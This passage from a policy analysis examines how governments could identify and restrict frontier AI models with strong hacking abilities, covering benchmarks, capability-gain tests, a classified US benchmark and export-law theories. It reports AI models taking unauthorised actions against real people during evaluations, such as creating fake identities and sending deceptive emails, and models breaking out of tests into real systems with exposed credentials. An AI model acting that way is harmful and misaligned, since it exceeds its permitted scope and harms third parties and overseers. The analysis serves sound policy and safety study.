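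Another proposal is to use pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss has the advantage of reflecting better algorithms as well as more compute. But Kaplan notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. If hacking skill comes largely from training in software engineering, a limit on loss alone would miss much of the increase in danger.

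### Scores on cyber tests

Testing what a model can do is a more direct approach, and companies already use it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies. Every policy in METR's original 2024 review set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark of model capabilities is a stronger basis for reviewing models than Biden's order.

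Gupta and Reddie want each benchmark to specify its data, scoring, test conditions and hardware. To test cyber capability, testers would give a model flawed programs in an isolated environment and ask it for working exploits. They would record how long it took to find each flaw and how often its exploits succeeded, under different levels of access to the target. This would measure the danger much more directly than a count of operations does. However, Gupta and Reddie's example of test material is the Juliet Test Suite, a public collection of small programs with planted flaws. A frontier model may well have seen it during training, and success on it would be weak evidence that the model could find a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system.

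Many older tests have similar weaknesses because they use staged puzzles or ask a model to rediscover flaws that maintainers have already fixed. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that the field is still testing "the most bare bones fundamentals" and is far from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells attack simulations, so Slater has a commercial interest in harder tests, but his criticism fits the pattern of the results. He says that Armadin's AI agents surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, with additional training and help from human experts.

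If a small company can raise scores that much, a score depends on more than the model. Developers who wanted a low score could test their model with poor tools, few attempts or a short time limit. They could also submit it with its safeguards on, which lower Fable 5's scores to those of an older model. A rule therefore has to specify which configuration the testers receive. Submitting an early version could also lower the score. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that US officials have asked companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible.

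A test tied to release could miss a model that a company uses only internally. The America First Policy Institute proposes that companies disclose any system, at any stage of development, that matches or exceeds their own best system on the government's benchmark. This would cover such models at the leading companies. But because it compares each company's systems only with its own best, it would also cover weak models from less advanced developers, unless the rule set a minimum level of capability.

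Cyber tests become outdated quickly. Axios quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that tests meant to last for years are "saturated in months". AISI's hardest simulated network stopped GPT-5.6 Sol but not GPT-6 Astra. A test can no longer rank the leading models once they all get full marks. A fixed pass mark would also cover more and more ordinary models as the field improved.

Slater recommends testing models on longer attacks in environments that resemble real company networks, and recording how much effort and money each attack takes. Such tests are more informative but also more dangerous. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and switched off key cyber safeguards for its evaluations. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and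 sending deceptive emails. AISI attributed the actions to a few connected behaviours and began building new network controls and live monitoring.

### Capability gain

A high score matters less if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) distinguishes a rule triggered by a sensitive capability from one based on how much a model adds to what an adversary already has. Anthropic appealed to the second kind of rule when it defended Fable 5 by saying that other models could do the same work.

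*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a way to measure such gains. In its biological example, novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model and some without, and testers compare their success rates. A cyber version could have two similar groups try to break into the same simulated company. To measure what a new model adds, the comparison group should have the best tools already available, including older models.

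Hoefer makes a good case for both kinds of rule. Restricting a capability that is already widespread burdens domestic companies and their allied customers, and keeps very little from a determined adversary. But nobody can take a capability back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of a gain may act too late. He also doubts that the agencies know enough about the world's models to judge gains at the frontier. He expects agencies to drift towards a rule based on capability alone because it is easier to run.

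Capability gain has a further weakness when models improve in small steps. Suppose a government restricts any model that raises attackers' success rate by more than ten percentage points over existing tools. If ten successive models each raise it by five points, none crosses the line, but together they raise the rate by fifty points. Measuring every model against the tools of a fixed year would catch the accumulated increase, but it would turn the rule back into a plain capability threshold.

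The result also depends on the attacker. Engineers with no security training gained a great deal from Mythos Preview's overnight exploits, but an experienced team at an intelligence agency might only save time. A developer could therefore reduce the measured gain by recruiting experts for the study, or by giving the comparison group unusually good tools. A rule would have to specify the type of attacker and fix the comparison tools in advance.

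Even a careful measurement of what a model adds to publicly available tools would soon be out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model published about five months after Mythos 5, roughly matched it in AISI's tests. By that measure, Mythos 5 then added almost nothing to what was publicly available. This is a reason to review restrictions often, but the original restriction may still have been useful, since five months could be valuable to people repairing software.

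Capability gain comes closest of the three candidates to the reason for restricting a model, but it is also the slowest to measure and the easiest to dispute. It would work best as a final check on a few models that had already exceeded a compute limit or done unusually well on cyber tests.

### The classified benchmark

The US government chose to draw the line with a test of cyber capability. The June 2 executive order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for benchmarking the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". The June 12 export order came well before the 60-day deadline, and nobody has shown that it was based on any such benchmark.

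The White House said on August 3 that the voluntary framework built around the benchmark was complete. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to Nolan's sources, the framework applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national-security risk, but officials had not clearly defined either condition. Open-weight models appear to be outside it. If so, the framework would exclude a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro however well it scored, which means it is not consistently based on capability. The exclusion may be realistic, since a Chinese company is unlikely to offer US officials a preview.

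A developer can cooperate with this system without knowing where the line is, because the order lets companies ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. A clear answer settles the question for at least that model. The order also expressly creates no mandatory licensing. Secrecy has plausible benefits too. If the test and threshold were public, the questions would soon end up in training data, developers could aim to score just below the threshold, and the tasks might reveal which attacks most worry the NSA.

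But asking works best for companies that already deal with the government. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit their models, and they worried that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Even a company with good access may learn the answer only after it has spent most of its training budget. De Mooy argues that developers should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model.

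She proposes publishing the threshold but keeping the assessment methods secret, as export rules have done for encryption and computer hardware. The comparison is only partly convincing, because an engineer can read the length of an encryption key from a product's design, but a model has no cyber score until someone runs the test. Telling developers that the limit is 70% on an exam they haven't seen would not help them much. The government could instead describe the abilities that trigger review, such as taking over a defended company network without human help, and say how reliably a model has to succeed. It could still keep the test networks secret. Developers could then build similar tests and make a reasonable estimate of whether their models would trigger review.

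A published standard would also need to specify the consequences of a test result. Hoefer notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, but no public rule connects specific findings to restrictions. Fable 5 shows why such a rule matters. If the Reuters source was right that the government had approved the release, that approval protected Anthropic for only three days.

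Outsiders still cannot check how well the benchmark works. Semafor compares the secrecy to approving drugs or testing cars by undisclosed methods, but suggests that the government may not yet have developed much of a method. In November the administration declined to give Protect Democracy key documents about the framework, despite a September agreement that followed the group's lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A developer without contacts in Washington therefore has to guess whether its next programming model is a "covered frontier model", and cannot tell whether officials would judge a rival's model by the same standard.

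## The argument for controlling the most capable models like weapons

Even a government that can reliably identify the models with the strongest cyber skills needs a reason to restrict them. Officials and analysts who favour strict controls have mostly argued for only part of the case, but together their claims form an argument with four premises:

1. The best models give attackers abilities they would otherwise lack.
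2. The possible harm is grave enough to justify national-security law, rather than ordinary product or criminal law.
3. Safeguards cannot reliably withhold those abilities, so releasing a guarded model still spreads them.
4. Denying access to the models costs attackers more than it costs defenders.

If all four are true, the government should decide who may use such a model, as it does with weapons. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If attackers can already do the same things without the model, restricting it doesn't reduce what they can do. If the harm is ordinary, prosecutors and regulators can deal with it. If safeguards work, a company can sell the model with the dangerous abilities blocked. And if controls hurt defenders more than attackers, they make everyone less safe, however dangerous the model is.

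### Who makes these claims

OpenAI's ratings of its own models support the first claim. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the GPT-6.2 system card rates both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of OpenAI's scale for dangerous capabilities.

The claim about grave harm has had support inside the Trump administration. Leicht and Phillips-Robins report that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for a system like the Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to prove a model safe before releasing it. This would be stricter than export licensing in one respect, because it would also cover sales to Americans. Even David Sacks, who dismisses most warnings about AI as hypothetical, conceded that the cyber risks of Mythos were "more on the real side".

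A legal version of this argument predates Mythos. In *AI Foundation Models and National Security*, Massey (2025), a lawyer in the US Marine Corps, argues that general-purpose models create security risks that the United States is not yet reducing. He wants to strengthen the laws on foreign investment and exports, and to regulate the models federally. He is most concerned about open-source models, because the investment and export laws apply to transactions, and anyone can download an open-source model without one.

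Sacks's demand that Anthropic fix or withdraw Fable 5 assumed that the model's safeguards could not be trusted, and Anthropic itself doubts that anyone can make a model jailbreak-proof. Lutnick's order to cut off foreign users makes sense only if the attackers among them lose more than the defenders. Krikorian, a critic of the order and chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, concedes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that an export control can provide "friction and time".

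A model could be as dangerous as officials fear even if export law were a poor way to control it, so claims about what models can do and the harm they could cause need to be assessed separately from the case for export controls.

### What the strongest models can do

AISI tests narrow skills with puzzles in which a model must break into a small system and retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. No model had solved any puzzle at that level before April 2025.

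A real attack links dozens of steps, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model works through by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, which includes industrial control equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts.

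Those networks had weak security, a route in that AISI had planted, and nobody defending them. AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. OpenAI's two Astra models partly resolved that doubt in the autumn by solving the Zero Energy range. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, followed standard defensive practice and planted no route in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, typically taking about 15 hours and costing $168. GPT-6 Astra, the older of the two, took about 43 hours and cost $429. Both models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

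At the newer model's price, attacking a hundred similar networks would cost about $17,000. But Zero Energy was in some ways easier to attack than a real company's network. It had automated defences but no security team watching for intruders. A configuration mistake also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended, so although they had no login details, they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The network was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI still regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because it expects the models can do more than the test showed.

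Models are also improving quickly. AISI estimates how long each of its narrow tasks would take an expert, and calculates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* found that, as of February 2026, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded this trend, but the tests had become too easy to measure by how much. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

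The evidence of a leap is much stronger for writing exploits than for finding the flaws they use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview. On CyScenarioBench, a set of complete attack scenarios, Mythos 5 succeeded in 36.7% of runs and Mythos Preview in 29.2%. Opus 4.8, which answers when Fable 5's safeguards block a request, succeeded in 16.6%.

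It is harder to tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious vulnerabilities than the 2025 average, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for its models, so these organisations were probably searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools.

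AI models have advanced most clearly at turning flaws into working attacks. That skill is most dangerous between a patch's release and its installation.

### How attackers have used AI

These tests measure what a model can do for someone who has it without its safeguards. Real attacks on record are less dramatic. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. The attackers use frameworks made for authorised security testing, which let AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

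The NCSC's account only weakly supports the claim that the best models provide new abilities. The NCSC attributes the rise largely to widely available frameworks, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC says the tools the agents used gave typical attackers no new capability. Ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

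AI did make the attackers faster, cheaper and more thorough. A gang that can look for every way into a thousand companies, rather than ten, has gained something important even if it learns no new technique. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that this pattern will continue, with attackers pursuing the same goals faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. The first premise is therefore more convincing as a claim about the quantity of attacks than about new kinds of attack. But a cheap open model can also increase the quantity, and requiring a licence for Mythos 5 would not prevent that.

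In several security evaluations that went wrong this summer, AI models from four large American developers got into real systems outside the test. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that most of them got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. This also suggests that many real systems are so poorly protected that an attacker does not need the strongest model. The strongest model's extra skill matters most against well-defended targets.

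Foreign intelligence services, which Lutnick named in his letter, are the attackers most interested in such targets, but they are also the least likely to lack the skill. James Lewis, in an essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), writes that at least four other countries have hacking abilities equal or close to those of the United States. He thinks the American advantage comes from the skill of the people using the tools, not the tools themselves. That makes a model like Mythos 5 more worrying, because it can supply some of the skill. The attackers who gain most are probably those who want to break into hardened systems but cannot hire enough experts, such as well-funded criminals or smaller states.

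### How grave the harm could be

Official warnings have become more serious. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally change cyber attack and defence within months rather than years. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) forecasts AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026) says that AI developers and government testers now treat a major terrorist attack using AI, whether cyber, biological or chemical, as a credible concern.

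Lewis considers much of this exaggerated. Automated tools for finding flaws have existed for years, he writes, and Mythos is only the latest, "or perhaps noisiest", of them. He suspects that Anthropic's warnings are partly publicity. His main objection is that controls on missiles and chemical and biological weapons rest on real examples of harm, whereas nobody has shown a comparable example for AI. He thinks that if the government had secret evidence, it should have released some of it.

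The charge of publicity is not very persuasive against the test results, because AISI sells no models and got its results independently. But Lewis is right about the missing examples. Officials said in both September and November that they had not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, nonetheless saw a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in incidents, because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

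Supporters of controls can reply that attackers have had little chance to use the strongest models. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to partners, and OpenAI put extra safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra before releasing it. If those precautions worked, few attacks would have happened. This reply is fair for 2026, but supporters shouldn't rely on it indefinitely, because attackers can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro without such precautions. Lewis's view will look much stronger if organisations see no serious new attacks over the next year or so, and much weaker if criminals start breaking into well-defended companies.

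The evidence must also meet a legal standard, which varies between national-security laws. Governments already control dual-use goods whose misuse would fall far short of mass killing. A model that could help a hostile intelligence service break into a power company plausibly belongs in that category. Treating it like a munition is harder to justify, because munitions rules limit help and training, which would burden hospitals and banks that want to use the model for defence. Nothing so far suggests that a cyberattack using one of these models would cause deaths on the scale of a nuclear or biological weapon. The evidence supports some national-security role for the government, but not yet the strictest controls.

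Secrecy makes the government's judgement hard to assess. Christakis notes in *The Anthropic episode* that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act if they had received a credible warning about Fable 5. But he cites a *New York Times* report that some of the American officials involved later considered the document that prompted the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the capabilities it described.

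### Whether other models do much the same

More than 80 security leaders objected in June that comparable capability already existed outside Anthropic. GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones, and AISI concluded that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Some of the comparisons were misleading, though. Epoch AI explains that several testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version Anthropic gave its partners was considerably stronger, but some older benchmarks were too easy to show the difference.

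The comparison with open-weight models depends even more on the test. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, so UK AISI / CAISI (2026) concluded that this ability was no longer limited to a few models. But the same model appeared far behind the best models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser. On average, the best models achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, on 20 of the 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

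In July, then, an open model could take over a small company network but could not write a serious browser exploit. The objection was right about the easy flaws in Amazon's report on Fable 5, which several models could find, but not about the full abilities of Mythos 5, which no open-weight model matched until Kimi K3.1 Pro. Even then, AISI found that neither model could complete its hardest range, and the leading closed models had moved further ahead.

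The delay is short but fairly consistent. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI put the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind on a broader set of tests. Restricting the strongest models can therefore keep an ability scarce for months, but probably not years.

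### From finding flaws to attacking

After finding a flaw, an attacker still has to write an exploit, deliver it, move through the network, avoid detection and then steal or damage something. Krikorian points out that most of the 1,596 flaws Anthropic had disclosed by late May were not working exploits. This objection would be very strong if the models were good only at finding flaws, since defenders can use a list of flaws at least as well as attackers can.

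But the largest measured improvement is in writing exploits, and the ranges also test movement through a network. AISI's published results don't show whether models can avoid detection, because they come from ranges with no security team responding to the attack. The NCSC found that real AI-assisted attacks were easy to spot. A company that monitors its network closely may therefore have a better chance of stopping an attack than the Zero Energy results suggest. Many small organisations have nobody monitoring their networks, so detection offers them little protection.

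### The case for giving defenders a head start

The objection with the most practical support is that the models help defenders, especially if defenders get access first. Mozilla's engineers fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of Firefox. AISI tested its own systems with several frontier models, and every model found something worth patching. The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most servers, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month this autumn. Krikorian argues that openness has always favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated.

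Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, disagrees, at least for the near future. He thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that autonomous defence is not mature enough to rely on. That difference seems plausible, because an attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something, while a hospital cannot let one experiment with its patient records. Finding flaws faster also helps only if someone fixes them, and maintainers are already far behind.

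This objection is compatible with controls on access, because defenders can get a head start only if somebody keeps the model from everyone else for a while, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. The disagreement is about who should control access and who should have it. The June order was a poor way to provide a head start because it also took Mythos 5 away from defenders who already had it.

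### Comparison with nuclear, biological and encryption controls

Calling a model a weapon suggests that the controls that worked for other dangerous technologies would also work for models. Those controls depended on how scarce the technology was, how easily inspectors could see it, and how much civilians needed it.

| Technology | Scarcity | Visibility | Civilian value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for nuclear weapons | Few states can make it | Inspectors can check plants and measure stocks | Power and medicine, usually with material unsuitable for bombs |
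| Dangerous pathogens | Some occur in nature; skill is a large barrier | A small laboratory is easy to hide | Vaccines and medical research, with much of the same equipment |
| Strong encryption | None once someone publishes the method | Copies are almost impossible to trace | Banking, shopping and private messages |
| Hosted frontier model | A few companies can train one | The provider can see how customers use it | Programming, research and repairing software |
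| Open-weight frontier model | None after release, except for the hardware to run it | Nobody can monitor private copies | The same, plus private use and modification |

A hosted model somewhat resembles nuclear material, because few organisations can make one and its owner can keep track of it. Once a developer publishes the weights, the model is more like encryption software, which anyone can copy. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Publishing the weights can therefore turn a reasonable candidate for weapons-style control into a hopeless one, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

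Encryption is also the closest legal precedent. Until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption as a munition. As Christakis notes, it restricted exports but left Americans free to use the same technology at home, much as the terms of the June order did. The comparison understates the danger in one respect, because encryption mostly protects information, whereas Mythos 5 can break into the computer that holds it. But both are valuable to the banks and companies that a government wants to protect, so restricting either one broadly weakens them.

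Biological weapons are a better comparison for the possible severity of misuse than for the speed of defence. Governments need years to stockpile equipment and build up protection against disease. Leicht and Phillips-Robins suggest that defenders may have needed only a few weeks' notice against Mythos, because they could use it privately to repair important software. That looks optimistic for small projects run by volunteers, given how many reported flaws remain open. Still, once users install a patch, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw, whichever model they use.

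Cyber abilities also spread much faster than nuclear ones. If a government took half a year to add Mythos 5 to a control list, anyone could already download an equivalent model by the time it finished.

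## What the law would control: weights, outputs or access

In June the Commerce Department avoided the delay of a control list by writing directly to Anthropic. But export law controls the movement of things, and a hosted model stays where it is. Commerce could try to control the model's weights, its outputs, or remote access to it. Each choice would require a licence for different activities.

Suppose a Canadian engineer living in California on a work visa asks Fable 5 to check her employer's code for security flaws. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a list of flaws and some repairs. Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to answer her, even though nothing crossed a border.

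### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department its power over dual-use exports, and the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and applies the rules. The rules cover "items", which may be physical goods, software or technology. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the Act defines technology narrowly, as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item.

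Sending or taking an item out of the United States is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country is a deemed export. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons. The engineer is a foreign person while she is on a work visa, but would stop being one the day she got a green card.

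An exporter first checks whether the rules cover the item, since they exempt most published information and software. It then looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The entry, the destination, the recipient and the intended use determine whether the exporter needs a licence from BIS, which permits particular transactions. Few items need a licence for export to Canada. An unlisted item usually doesn't need one unless it is going to a forbidden user or use.

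An is-informed letter requires few of these steps. It is private and can cover an item that is on no list. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that BIS has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes before publishing a broader rule. BIS can also change its published rules quickly. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), an unrelated rule, cites a section of the Act that lets the bureau act without first inviting public comment.

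The June letter used this tool far more broadly than the chip letters had, because it applied to every foreign person in the world.

### The two legal grounds of the June letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the Export Control Reform Act. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, including by informing a company that it needs a licence. But the provision applies to technologies that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies, which must consider how far other countries have developed the same technologies. If the government made such a finding about Fable 5 or Mythos 5, it has not published it.

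The second ground, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence for any item the rules cover if there is an unacceptable risk that it will be diverted to military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking skills provide a factual basis for this concern, but finds no precedent for using the section to restrict every foreign person.

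Canada is not one of the countries of concern. To justify blocking the engineer, Commerce would have to argue that anything available to a Canadian might be passed on to China or Russia. That is plausible for weights, which anyone who holds them can copy, but much less plausible for a list of bugs in her employer's code.

Neither provision makes access to a model an export. Commerce can use them only if the model counts as an item and letting someone use it counts as exporting or releasing it.

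### Weights

Weights fit export law best, because they are a file that a company can send abroad or hand to someone. If the law controlled weights, Anthropic would need a licence to copy them to a foreign server or to give a foreign employee in San Francisco direct access to them. The Canadian engineer could carry on as before, because she never receives the weights. Rozenshtein warns that this could shut out some of the researchers a company needs to repair its safeguards, and would eventually make it hard for American companies to hire foreign talent.

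BIS has written one control of this kind, the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule mainly restricted advanced chips but also put model weights on the control list as ECCN 4E091. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the entry covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations and required a licence to send their weights anywhere in the world. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception if they stored the weights securely and kept them out of China and other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights that foreign developers had trained on controlled chips.

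The entry exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight model. A developer could therefore avoid the control by publishing its weights.

Sources disagree about when this control ended. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded the Diffusion Rule as soon as he returned to office, while Harvard Law Review dates the rescission to May 2025. According to the official account, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, never enforced it, and formally removed it with a new rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the new rule deleted ECCN 4E091.

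For about eighteen months, the regulations contained a control that BIS had promised not to enforce. This confused companies. According to Holland & Knight (2026), BIS received questions about whether an older licence requirement for chips still applied after the Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different section. ECCN 4E091 was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, but he did not rely on it.

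Its removal also leaves unclear whether the deemed-export rule covers foreign employees' access to weights. The rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can hardly read. BIS had classed weights as technology, indicated by the E in 4E091. A developer could now argue that weights are closer to object code because they are also meant for a machine. According to Harvard Law Review, though, access to weights is probably still a release of technology.

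BIS could restrict weights again, by letter or by rule. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish technical limits under ECCN 0Y521, a holding category for items with no entry of their own. Unlike a private letter to Anthropic, published limits would show other developers which models worry the government.

### What the model writes

Export controls may already cover some of a model's answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that if a model writes instructions for making a controlled radar component, the law treats them as it would treat instructions from a human engineer. The article reports that the Law Reform Institute, working with an expert on the munitions rules, tested models from four leading US developers using straightforward questions and no jailbreaks. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled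 technical data for at least one category of military equipment. Nobody built anything to check the information, so some of it may have been wrong.

The provider of a hosted model would need the licence. The user receives the information, so she can't be its exporter, while the provider decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a provider could be liable even if a user had obtained the information with a jailbreak. If an American colleague asked the question and passed a controlled answer to the Canadian engineer, the colleague would be the one releasing it.

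Published information is exempt, and providers could argue that models mostly repeat it. Just Security accepts that this is true of many answers, but points out that a model can also combine scattered facts into something nobody has published. Sending an answer to one user also doesn't count as publishing it, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

Rozenshtein suggests that some answers about hacking might count as technology because people need them to develop or use controlled equipment and software for cyberattacks. The engineer's bug list and repairs would probably not qualify. US rules on "intrusion software" mainly cover tools for generating and delivering it, and the technology for developing it, with exemptions for reporting vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. A working exploit with a full explanation of how to build others like it would be harder to classify.

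Lutnick did not take this route. He named the two models in his letter but did not say which controlled items their answers would help someone develop, produce or use. Harvard Law Review adds that answers a model hasn't written yet give at most potential access to technology, and BIS does not count potential access as a release.

A control on outputs would target the danger more precisely than the June order did, but providers would struggle to comply with it. An expert can need hours to decide whether a document is controlled, and the result depends on who receives it and where, which users can lie about. In Just Security's example, a Canadian in Canada might receive an answer without a licence, but sending the same answer to a South African in the United States could be a deemed export, and sending it to a Russian in Russia could be illegal. The article therefore recommends strict rules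 for the most sensitive subjects and more flexible ones elsewhere, since no filter will stop every controlled answer. If a classifier blocks exploits for everyone, providers don't have to establish who is asking, but it also blocks American defenders.

### Remote use of a hosted model

The June order rested on the broader theory that a provider exports or releases a model by letting a foreign person use it. This is the only theory under which the engineer's request would need a licence regardless of what the answer contained.

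BIS had taken the opposite view for years. According to Mayer Brown, its advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 said that using software remotely on someone else's server was not an export, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. The opinions are still on the BIS website, and the industry has relied on them. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The engineer sees an answer, but not the weights, architecture or source code.

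Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If that works well enough, access could amount to a slow release of the model. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. Harvard Law Review answers with the example of object code. A skilled person can, with much effort, work back from object code to source code, but giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

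The comparison may understate how useful distillation is to a rival, but one code review reveals almost nothing about how to build Fable 5. The distillation argument supports limits on bulk querying by companies that might copy the model, but it gives little reason to block an engineer who wants code reviewed.

Anthropic could also have argued that Fable 5 was exempt as published software, because it was available to the public. Harvard Law Review calls this defence plausible. But it is hard to combine with the first defence, because Anthropic can hardly claim to have published a model that users never receive.

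Sanctions law covers services more readily than export law does, and the Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia. But the main sanctions statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, protects "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. Harvard Law Review therefore considers sanctions an even weaker basis for the June order than export law.

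### The Remote Access Security Act

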